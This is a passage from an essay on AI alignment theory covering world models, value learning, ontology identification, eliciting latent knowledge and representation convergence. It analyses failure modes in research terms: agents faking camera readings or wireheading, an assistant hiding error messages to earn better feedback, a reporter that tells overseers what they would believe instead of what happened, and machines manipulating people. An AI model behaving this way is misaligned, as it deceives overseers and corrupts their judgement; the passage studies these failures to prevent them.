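An earlier theorem, proved by Richens and Everitt in 2024, seems closer to discovery. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises it as showing that an agent which performs well under many changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. But the agent in the theorem receives a description of each change and returns a suitable way of acting, so it doesn't have to find out what has changed. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision affects the outcome only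 directly. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a forum post, calls this assumption "pretty major". In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to some problems where the assumption doesn't hold.

### When stored answers run out

The claim that a general agent must build models itself therefore needs other arguments. One is that no designer can prepare an agent for every situation. The forum post *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* describes a hypothetical agent that stores good responses to as many situations as its memory allows, then reuses the response to whichever stored situation is most similar to the present one. This works if the two are usually similar enough. Otherwise, training or evolution favours agents that work out what state the environment is in and calculate a response.

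For example, 40 yes-or-no features can describe about a trillion situations. If each stored response works for its original situation and for every situation that differs from it in one or two features, it covers 821 situations. A million stored responses would then cover fewer than one situation in a thousand.

The argument depends on a measure of similarity under which similar situations call for similar actions, and the post's author doesn't know how to define one in general. The argument is also better evidence that an agent must infer its present situation than that it must discover new rules. A chess program encounters countless positions it has never stored, but its programmer can supply all the rules.

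*Convergence Towards World-Models* considers a system that doesn't know what its rewards depend on. If its actions take three steps to affect the reward, it also has to account for everything else that influences the result during those steps. The post argues that the system should therefore learn as much as possible about its environment and then search for the source of the reward. But it also describes how the system may settle early on a nearby variable that usually goes with reward, become good at controlling it, and never replace that strategy. The networks that learned only shortest routes through Manhattan also stopped short of a complete model, so pressure to improve doesn't guarantee one.

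### LeCun's case for learned models

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) compares a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with the self-driving systems of the time, which needed millions of trials in simulation. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed the difference to a model of the world that people learn mostly by watching. With such a model, a teenager who has never driven on snow may still know that it is slippery and slow down.

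In his proposed design, the world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of possible actions. Another part of the system searches for actions with a low predicted cost. The model ignores details that don't matter, such as the movement of individual leaves beside the road. It also works at several levels of detail, so it can predict that a cook making crêpes will fetch flour and eggs without predicting each hand movement.

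The driving example is evidence that a learned model is useful, but it doesn't show that the learner must build one during the task. The teenager brings well over a decade of experience to the first lesson. A machine could perhaps start with similar knowledge from its designers or its training, and then it would also learn to drive quickly.

Whether it would then count as general depends partly on the definition. In 2019 François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, which makes learning part of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition refers to success across a wide range of environments, and the agent has to find out which one it is in. Richens and colleagues instead require an agent to achieve many goals in a single environment. The delivery robot with the factory-made map could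 be general in their sense, but it would do badly under the other two definitions if it couldn't cope with a new building.

### Knowledge inherited from people

Large language models are the best evidence that an agent can be broadly useful without discovering much for itself. Their training data describe many environments that people have already investigated. A model can explain how to repair a bicycle without having touched one, and with the right software it can look up a manual, query a database or follow a user's instructions. These sources supply much of the structure that Pierce and Kuipers's robot had to find by moving around.

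*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) contrasts the success of such models with the view, which it associates with Brooks, that an intelligent agent must interact with the physical world. Their success is strong evidence that an intelligent agent doesn't need a body. It is weaker evidence that nobody has to discover the structure of the world, because people had already discovered much of it before they wrote the text from which training extracted a model.

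An inherited model can also have gaps. Spiegel points out in The Gradient that a list of Othello moves determines the state of the board, but there is no reason to think text determines a complete picture of the physical world. Instructions have gaps too. A manual may describe an older version of the machine, and the agent still has to work out which real lever the manual refers to.

Language models can be broadly useful even when they are poor at discovering how an unfamiliar environment works. The leading models of March 2026 were already useful for many kinds of work but failed almost completely at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which their successors mastered by December. So an agent doesn't need much of this capacity to be useful in environments that people have already described. It needs more to be reliable in environments that its designers didn't anticipate and its training data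 didn't cover, and how much more depends on how much of the model it starts with still applies. A robot that knows how doors work only has to find out which ones are locked, but one whose controls have been secretly reversed has to revise its model of its own actions.

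## Why does value learning depend on a discovered world model?

Take the earlier example of a machine that is meant to put a real apricot on a plate. It has a camera, and it gets a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot and presses a button. The goal concerns the hidden state of the environment, but the reward depends only on what the observer and the camera pick up. A photograph of an apricot, held in the right place, could produce the same readings. If a reading of "apricot" earns 10 points and effort costs points, the two ways of scoring disagree:

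| What the machine does | Reading | Cost of effort | Score if the reading counts | Score if the state counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetches an apricot | apricot | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| shows a photograph | apricot | 1 | 9 | −1 |

This is another case of aliasing. The two states produce the same current reading, so no function of that reading can give them different scores. A function of the machine's whole history could, because that history may include picking up the photograph. But the function would need a model of how photographs affect what the camera records, and a machine with such a model can also work out how to fake the reading.

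Soares points out that an agent maximising such a reward will pursue the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward. Designers can't easily guarantee that. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an automated search for a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The search found a circuit that acted as a radio and picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

If the designers add a sensor to detect tampering, the agent can tamper with that sensor too. They could instead penalise a series of tricks during training and hope that the agent learns to avoid faking in general. But the agent might learn only that it should not interfere with the camera, and do nothing if somebody else held a photograph in front of it.

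### Utility over a learned model

Two proposals from 2011 are meant to give the agent a better goal than its reward. Both use a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, treated the right utility function as something the agent has to learn. The agent considers every history $h$ of actions and observations that might follow an action $a$, and scores the action by

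$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The second sum averages over the utility functions $U$ that might be right, using the probabilities the agent would assign after that history. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. Suppose each is equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and calling ahead subtracts 0.1. Flying straight to either place has an expected utility of 0.5, while calling first has 0.9. If the drone evaluated the call using its current probabilities, both destinations would seem equally good even after the call, so calling would seem a waste.

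The rule takes the probabilities $P(U \mid h)$ as given, and if they are chosen badly, the agent has a new way to cheat. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. For example, if the office is nearer, the drone could send itself a message saying "I'm at work". It would gain nothing from this if its probabilities accounted for who sent the message, but for that it needs a model of where messages come from.

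Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had the agent first infer the most probable model $q$ of its environment and then calculate utility from the states $z$ within that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

He tested the idea on the "delusion box", a device imagined by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. They had argued that an agent that maximises observed reward would use the box.

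Hibbard's small environment has three yes-or-no variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance at each step of taking the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and earns utility when its action matches the third. The third always equals the value one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. If the agent turns on the box, it sees false readings and has to extrapolate the pattern. After about 100 steps, its best guess would be right only about 66% of the time. It therefore leaves the box off, because false readings add no utility and hide the information it needs to match the third variable.

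This reason for honesty disappears in an environment without chance, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe the world. Hibbard also gave only examples, not a proof for agents in general. Everitt and Hutter showed that defining utility over model states does not guarantee honesty, because some of these utility functions still give the agent a reason to delude itself. For example, if a designer defined utility as the number on the reward counter, the agent would want to fake that number, even though the counter is part of the world.

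The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard described the target as the variable that the sensors don't show. If the learned model contained two such variables, or none, this description wouldn't identify the target, and the agent would fail or have to keep looking. He thought designers know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work there, but that nobody could define such a utility function for a completely unknown environment. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he added that errors in the model become errors in the utility function, so the agent should keep updating both.

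### An agent inside the world it models

Hibbard's agent is separate from its environment, but a real agent's camera, reward button and memory are all parts of the world. Soares described two problems for such an agent: how to infer the universe that contains it, and how to achieve goals about that universe.

Solomonoff's method doesn't solve the first problem, because it requires the agent to do more computation than its environment. Suppose an agent considers only worlds that a computer could simulate in at most a million steps per turn. The agent itself needs more than a million steps per turn to compare them. The real world contains the agent and has to carry out the agent's computation too, so it exceeds the limit, and the agent gives it a probability of zero.

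It is also unclear how to score such an agent. Solomonoff's game rewards correct predictions, but an agent inside the world could build better sensors, or make its surroundings easier to predict. A rule that rewarded only accuracy might favour an agent that sat in a dark room.

For the second problem, Soares argued that a score should depend on what happens in the world instead of what the agent observes. Scoring then requires finding the things people care about within a model of that world, which is difficult even when the model is accurate. Both problems matter for value learning because an agent stores its estimate of people's values in physical memory. If its model of the world leaves out that memory, the agent can't foresee that a plan would corrupt the estimate.

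### Inferring values from behaviour

Writing down a utility function for everything people care about would be very hard, so researchers have looked for ways to infer one from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of states and actions and looks for a reward function $R$ that would explain them. Many versions assume that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes:

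$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}$$

$Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the best action. If someone chooses tea over coffee three times out of four and $\beta$ is 1, the inferred expected total reward is higher for tea by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

Calculating $Q_R$ requires a model of what actions lead to. If an observer's model doesn't include rain in the afternoon, someone who packs an umbrella on a dry morning will seem to enjoy carrying umbrellas.

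Even with an accurate world model, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes all behaviour equally good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that a learner can know enough to imitate an expert without being able to tell which reward function the expert has. Algorithms use different principles to choose among the candidates.

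The method also assumes that the record contains what the person knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe Treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If the record omits blood pressure, then under the standard method B appears better and the doctors appear to be wrong a quarter of the time. A machine that acted on this result would give everyone B, which is the wrong treatment for the patients with low blood pressure.

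Their own method searches for the smallest changes to each patient's reward function that would make the doctors' choices look optimal. In their experiments, the changes were larger when more information was missing. The method can't recover the missing information, and it works only if we assume the doctors are good at their jobs. Someone who trusted the records more than the doctors would conclude from the same data that the doctors had chosen badly.

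### Finding the person in the data

A table of states and actions already depends on a lot of interpretation, because someone has had to decide which part of the world is the person, which of their movements are choices, and what else they could have done.

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, objects that a machine would have none of this if it learned its model from scratch. Suppose a robot watches someone soak lentils. Its model consists of unlabelled patterns built out of other patterns, so it registers only that "Pattern 957823" and some others are active. Before the robot can use inverse reinforcement learning, it has to find the person's deliberate actions among these patterns.

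One partial solution is to give human input a fixed channel. If the person works at a keyboard, the designer can declare that every keystroke is a deliberate action, and the machine can learn to predict keystrokes without first locating a human in its model. But someone else might use the keyboard, or the machine might manipulate the person typing. Even a perfect prediction of someone's keystrokes wouldn't describe what they want. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested deriving the person's goals from a mathematical definition of goal-directed behaviour, but said this might require knowing what the person would do in situations that never arise.

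People evidently infer each other's goals without a special channel. Byrnes, for example, can stand in a kitchen and work out what the cook is trying to do. Kosoy answered that this may be easy only because both are human and the cook is doing something ordinary. Human brains may also start with helpful innate structure that a machine would lack.

Another reply is to build part of the model by hand. A designer can represent the world as a network of linked variables, specify some of the links and let the machine learn the rest. Engineers who build industrial robots and self-driving cars often combine hand-written and learned parts this way.

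Byrnes doubts that this would work for a very capable machine, which would keep adding variables. If the designer's model of a person was crude, the machine might build a better one from new, unlabelled parts, as it would for a complicated engine. Any concern for people that the designer had attached to the hand-written model would then no longer apply to real people. The machine might also apply the hand-written model too widely, for example to teddy bears, and trade people's welfare against theirs.

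A defender of hand-built models replied that designers needn't label every concept. One variable can represent a huge part of the world's state, including all the learned detail, and designers can add some safety features without decoding that detail. This answer is reasonable for those safety features but weaker for value learning, because a person's options and beliefs are part of the undecoded detail.

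### One behaviour, opposite values

Suppose the machine has found the person, Ana, and knows what she can do. Each evening she chooses between an apple and a cake, and always takes the cake.

| How Ana chooses | What the apple is worth to her | What the cake is worth to her | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes what she values more | 0 | 1 | cake |
| takes what she values less | 1 | 0 | cake |
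| takes cake by habit | any value | any value | cake |

The second row could be true, since Ana may be trying to eat better but giving in every night. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the same ambiguity arises for any behaviour. They call the link between values and behaviour a planner, $p$, so a person with reward function $R$ behaves according to $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, at least one planner connects the two, such as the planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward function.

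Watching Ana in more situations doesn't help. For any planner $p$, we can define an opposite planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R)$$

A person who is good at getting what she wants behaves the same way in every situation as a person who wants the opposite and is equally good at preventing herself from getting it.

This matters when the machine has to act. Whether it serves Ana an apple or a cake, it could be wrong, and choosing by coin toss loses half of the possible value on average. More generally, whatever the machine does, it loses at least half as much as it possibly could under some reward function consistent with the behaviour it observed.

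A preference for simple explanations can lead a learner to the wrong account of what people value, although it usually helps in choosing between models that fit equally well. The explanation that people always want to do exactly what they are doing takes barely more code than a description of their behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to separate values from mistakes. It might have to include how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. If these details take an extra 1,000 bits, Solomonoff's prior gives the unrealistic explanation about $2^{1000}$ times as much weight. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such unrealistic explanations are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. They argued less formally that realistic ones are more complex, partly because people disagree so much about what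 is rational.

The reward function we infer from someone's behavior depends on the beliefs we attribute to them, just as it depends on the planner we assume. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice calls. If she judged by the odds, she expected to win and wants the money. If she judged by Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and may want to flatter him. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is rational under both.

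An observer could settle the matter by examining Alice's reasoning, because an estimate based on cards differs from one based on Bob's manner. But the observer would have to know which activity in her brain represents Bob's cards. This is Byrnes's problem applied to a brain instead of a machine's model.

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Their result leaves value learning possible, but a machine needs some of these assumptions as well as observations. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a method must either assume how people turn values into behaviour or learn this from data. Supervised learning takes the second route and requires training examples labelled with the correct values, so the assumptions enter through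 whoever supplied the labels.

### When people see only part of the world

People act on incomplete information, so a value learner must also estimate what they believed. Some earlier methods avoided this step. One of them, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), started from a record of the agent's beliefs and actions and checked whether each action was the best one given the belief.

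Nobody has such a record for people. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, estimates the agents' beliefs from their behaviour and then infers their rewards given those estimates. Inferring both together remains future work. According to the study, the data also contain little evidence about rewards in situations the agents never entered, and the estimates for those situations depend mostly on the learner's built-in preferences.

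Other work relaxes further assumptions about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning, such as a newcomer who takes the wrong bus in the first week, whereas many earlier methods assumed that the way a person acts stays fixed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people who overlook something while showing a robot a task. The robot asks for more demonstrations that account for the neglected features, and weights the two sets differently.

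*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) calculates how mistakes in a world model affect the inferred values. The learner sees pairs of episodes and is told which one a person prefers. It uses a learned POMDP to estimate the hidden states in each episode, then fits a reward function to the preferences. One part of the paper's bound on the error in the reward function shrinks as people compare more episodes, another comes from the faulty model, and a third comes from a term that keeps the fitting stable. Collecting more preferences therefore doesn't remove the error that the model causes.

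The model's errors might also build up, because each belief state depends on the one before. Zolnouri and Cayci proved that they stay limited on average if

$$\alpha = (1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Here $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next states that can follow two different states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the readings that two states produce. With overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the average error never exceeds twice what a single update can add. In the ring of three cells, each cell leads to a different next cell, so $\kappa_P$ is zero and the condition fails. It would probably also fail for a person's long-term goals, since they persist much longer than one step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the errors may stay small even when it fails.

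In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the people who judge a machine see only part of what it did. In their example, an assistant fails to install some software and hides the error message. A user who takes the absence of an error message as a good sign prefers this to a failure with the error shown, so training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. The user is in the same position as the camera pointed at the plate. They proved that, when each state always gives the same observation, standard training on such feedback can produce machines that seem to perform better than they do, that waste effort to make a good impression, or both.

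A learner with an accurate model of the user's beliefs can sometimes correct for this. Suppose a silent log leaves the user thinking it equally likely that the assistant did nothing or hid a failure. From the user's feedback, the learner can infer that these outcomes are worth −2 on average, but not whether they are worth −1 and −3 or −3 and −1. Feedback on other logs may resolve this, and Lang and colleagues showed that in some environments the feedback determines the value of every episode up to a constant. In others, the ambiguity remains even with unlimited feedback and an exact model of the user's beliefs.

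### What a better world model can't settle

A better model would prevent many of these mistakes. With one, a machine could distinguish an apricot from a photograph of one, infer that the doctors were responding to blood pressure, and estimate what the user thought a silent log meant. It could also predict which outcomes people would regret.

The machine in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof has a perfect model of the environment and can predict everything the person will do, but it still can't tell which of the person's actions are mistakes. Brain scans, interviews and further observation may settle this when combined with suitable assumptions, but without any assumptions they only give the machine more behaviour to explain.

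A better model of people also makes it easier to influence them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the products. A machine that has learned a person's values correctly might still manipulate them. If the person sometimes acts against their own values, a machine that maximises those values can do better by taking over the person's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, which many people would want such a machine to respect.

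## How can values be attached to a model that the machine built itself?

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, considers a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because its definition is much crisper than that of most things people want. It consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a programmer who writes this definition into a machine whose model of the world is a list of atoms. Each entry gives the atom's element as a number, which is 6 for carbon, followed by the atoms it bonds to. The programmer's rule counts every 6 that bonds to exactly four other 6s.

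Later the machine learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and builds a more accurate model from them. The new model contains no 6s. Under the old rule, no possible future contains any diamond, so the rule gives the machine no reason to prefer one action to another.

An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. The ontology identification problem is to find what a goal refers to in an ontology that the goal's author didn't write, and to keep finding it when the ontology changes.

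Forbidding the machine to change its ontology doesn't help. Arbital considers a machine that can only believe in worlds made of indivisible atoms. Its simplest explanation for the results of quantum experiments would be that an enormous computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the machine's webcam. The machine would then try to make more diamond in the world that contains the computer and ignore diamonds in ours.

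New physics is an extreme case. The machine is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics, and that could also break the rule. When a neural network learns its whole model from data, the programmer has no familiar ontology to start from.

Some cases also need a decision about values. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so the old definition doesn't settle whether a diamond made of it counts. The machine could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model.

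### When people's own models are wrong

People's goals have the same difficulty, because people also describe the world with models. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it's unclear what a helpful machine should do.

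Ghosts are an unusual example, but people infer most of what they care about. We see a smile and infer happiness. We can care whether people we will never meet are happy, even though we will never have enough evidence to know. In learned models, such things are called latent variables. They are part of a person's model, but the person doesn't sense them directly.

The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to such variables, if any do. A machine that adopted the person's model would inherit its mistakes, including the ghosts, but one that used a better model might have no variable for what the person values. Wentworth thinks many concepts do have a counterpart. "Tree", for example, refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

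### Translating the goal into the new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a utility function when the ontology changes. His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

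The method looks for a table $\varphi$ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state it might correspond to. It also looks for a second table that translates back. With a good pair of tables, either model can do the other's work. The agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of a step there and translate the result back, and this should match the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same readings. A search adjusts both tables to make the total mismatch as small as possible. The utility of a new state $s$ is then an average over old states $t$:

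$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \varphi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

This was the best result of ten searches. The last column applies it to a second, invented goal, in which the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| New cell | Old cell | Utility for "stand at the right end" | Utility for "the further right, the better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
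| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Both translations seem sensible, but de Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and motors.

The method compares only how states behave, so if the corridor had two side rooms that looked and behaved alike, it might translate a goal about one into a goal about the other. Identifiability theorems allow this kind of relabelling, which is normally harmless, but here it matters which room is which. The search also returns its best table even when the new model contains nothing like the old goal, though a large remaining mismatch would at least be a warning. Hibbard's agent would instead fail or keep looking.

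### Teaching the concept with labelled examples

Designers who can't read the machine's model could show it pictures labelled "diamond" and "no diamond". Arbital suggests having the machine look in its model for whatever causes the diamond pictures. The designers can use the same pictures again after the model changes. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the whole problem arises only from hand-written definitions, because whatever first taught the machine what a programmer was could teach it again under the new physics.

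This is a good reply to the rule that counts 6s. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the diamond, the lighting, the camera and the judgement of the person who chose the label. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, a person ranks possible worlds from pictures, and a machine infers what people value from the rankings. A genocide is taking place in some of the worlds, but the person notices it and ranks the world low only when the pictures include news coverage of mass graves. The machine may infer that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

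### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this failure for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge some of the predicted videos, another network learns to imitate their judgements, and a search chooses the plan with the best predicted judgement. That plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera.

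To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so its internal variables should contain the information that someone has tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a network that reads those variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

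There are at least two ways for a reporter to do well in training. A direct translator works out where the diamond is from the predictor's variables and puts the answer in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody enters | a diamond | yes | yes |
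| a clumsy thief takes the diamond | an empty stand | no | no |
| a clumsy thief covers the camera and is seen doing it | a thief, then a diamond | no | no |
| a skilled thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | a diamond | no | yes |

People can label only the first three rows reliably, and the two reporters agree on all three. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes. More cameras would let people label more cases, but a sufficiently clever plan could fool those too.

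A preference for simple reporters may not help either. If the predictor's ontology is very different from ours, translating it could take more computation than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues considered richer training sets and penalties meant to favour the direct translator, and found a possible failure for each. They count a method as failing if it breaks in any plausible case, however unlikely. Their analysis therefore shows that training on labels isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would produce the wrong reporter in practice.

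### Variables that different models must share

Translation would be safer if we knew in advance that the machine's model contained a counterpart of our concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is so. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

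$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

The first condition, mediation, means $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The second, redundancy, means either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close to meeting both conditions. We can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk barely help us predict those of a distant one.

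If Alice's variable $\Lambda$ meets both conditions, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's variable, provided that his also satisfies mediation. This is because both parts contain the value of $\Lambda$, and Bob's variable has to account for everything the parts have in common. No weaker conditions would guarantee this. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable, so $\Lambda$ has to be recoverable from each.

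The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most tosses in each batch were heads. The two results nearly always match, and knowing one leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

Suppose that the diamond is in the vault half the time and that two cameras each report correctly nine times in ten, with independent mistakes. The diamond's presence satisfies mediation, but one camera leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, so redundancy fails. With two groups of 25 such cameras, either group is enough to determine almost perfectly whether the diamond is there. The diamond's presence is then very nearly a natural latent, and any other model that explains the agreement between the groups must contain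 the diamond's presence.

But if one hacker can fake all the cameras at once, the variable that both groups reveal is whether the cameras show a diamond. The theorem guarantees a translation for that variable, but not for whether the diamond is actually there. So natural latents don't remove the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator unless the observations include something the hacker can't fake.

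The theorem has other limits. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. When there is one, the theorem guarantees a function from Bob's variable to Alice's, but that function may be hard to find. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, criticises the research for having too few worked examples and for connecting the mathematics only loosely to the different kinds of concept people use. Temperature is a favourable case, but nobody has shown that "consent" or "wellbeing" meets the theorem's conditions.

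Whether trained systems organise themselves around such variables is a further question. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth treats the structure of the world and the internal structure of a trained system as separate subjects, so the claim that they match could turn out to be false.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on the same representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. They gave 1,024 pictures to image networks and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each network's representation and measured the proportion the two networks shared. More capable language models tended to agree more with the image networks.

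*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise for reasons unrelated to the world. Larger networks have wider layers, which can look similar by chance. They also have more layers, which give more chances to find a good match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely exceeds. For example, if the real score is 0.5 and that level is 0.4, the corrected score is $(0.5 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4)$, or 0.17.

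One popular measure, CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close together but not on the overall arrangement.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that some large-scale structure converges as well. They connected all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that two representations shared. Agreement was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with size. They then also required the lengths of shared links, or the distances to shared neighbours, to match. The tolerance $\tau$ sets how strictly:

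| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight of a match when distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remains | Link score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so it is more informative that the advantage of larger models also faded. Networks seem to represent mostly the same things as related, but they differ much more in how closely related those things are.

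Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. With only 1,024 items to compare, a picture of a car may have just a few other vehicles as possible neighbours. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched among 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the proportion of the ten nearest neighbours that an image network and a language model shared fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the image network's nearest neighbours might, for example, be cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same model of car. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data continued to agree.

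Text models can agree closely with one another. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between pairs of models that turn texts into vectors, without showing it which vectors came from the same text. They trained it to produce vectors that resembled the target model's own, to recover the original vector when translating there and back, and to preserve the relations between vectors. On ordinary questions and encyclopedia answers, the translator ranked the correct match first among about 8,000 candidates for 82 to 100% of texts. On medical records, which differed from its training data, it did so for 1 to 100%, depending on the pair of models. De Blanc had hoped for this kind of translation between ontologies, but here the two ontologies came from similar training on similar text.

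Some similarity may also come from the design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 between trained ones. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can be high for unrelated networks, so the size of this difference is hard to interpret. Still, a high score alone isn't evidence that two networks have discovered the same thing.

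For value learning, the most important comparison is between models and people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) had five language models and 20 people rate 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. Larger models came closer to people, but size explained only about 16% of the variation, and the improvement was uneven across dimensions. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) studied abstract concepts. When the researchers named dimensions such as emotion and asked for ratings, models reached 78.4% of the level of agreement found among people. When models described the same concepts freely, they reached 31.8%. So the models had access to the human distinctions but didn't use them by default the way people do.

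### Finding the concept inside the network

If the network contains the concept, designers could try to locate it and connect the goal to it directly. Researchers used probes to do something similar for the Othello board, where they could check every square. For most human concepts, designers could check the result only against examples that people have labelled.

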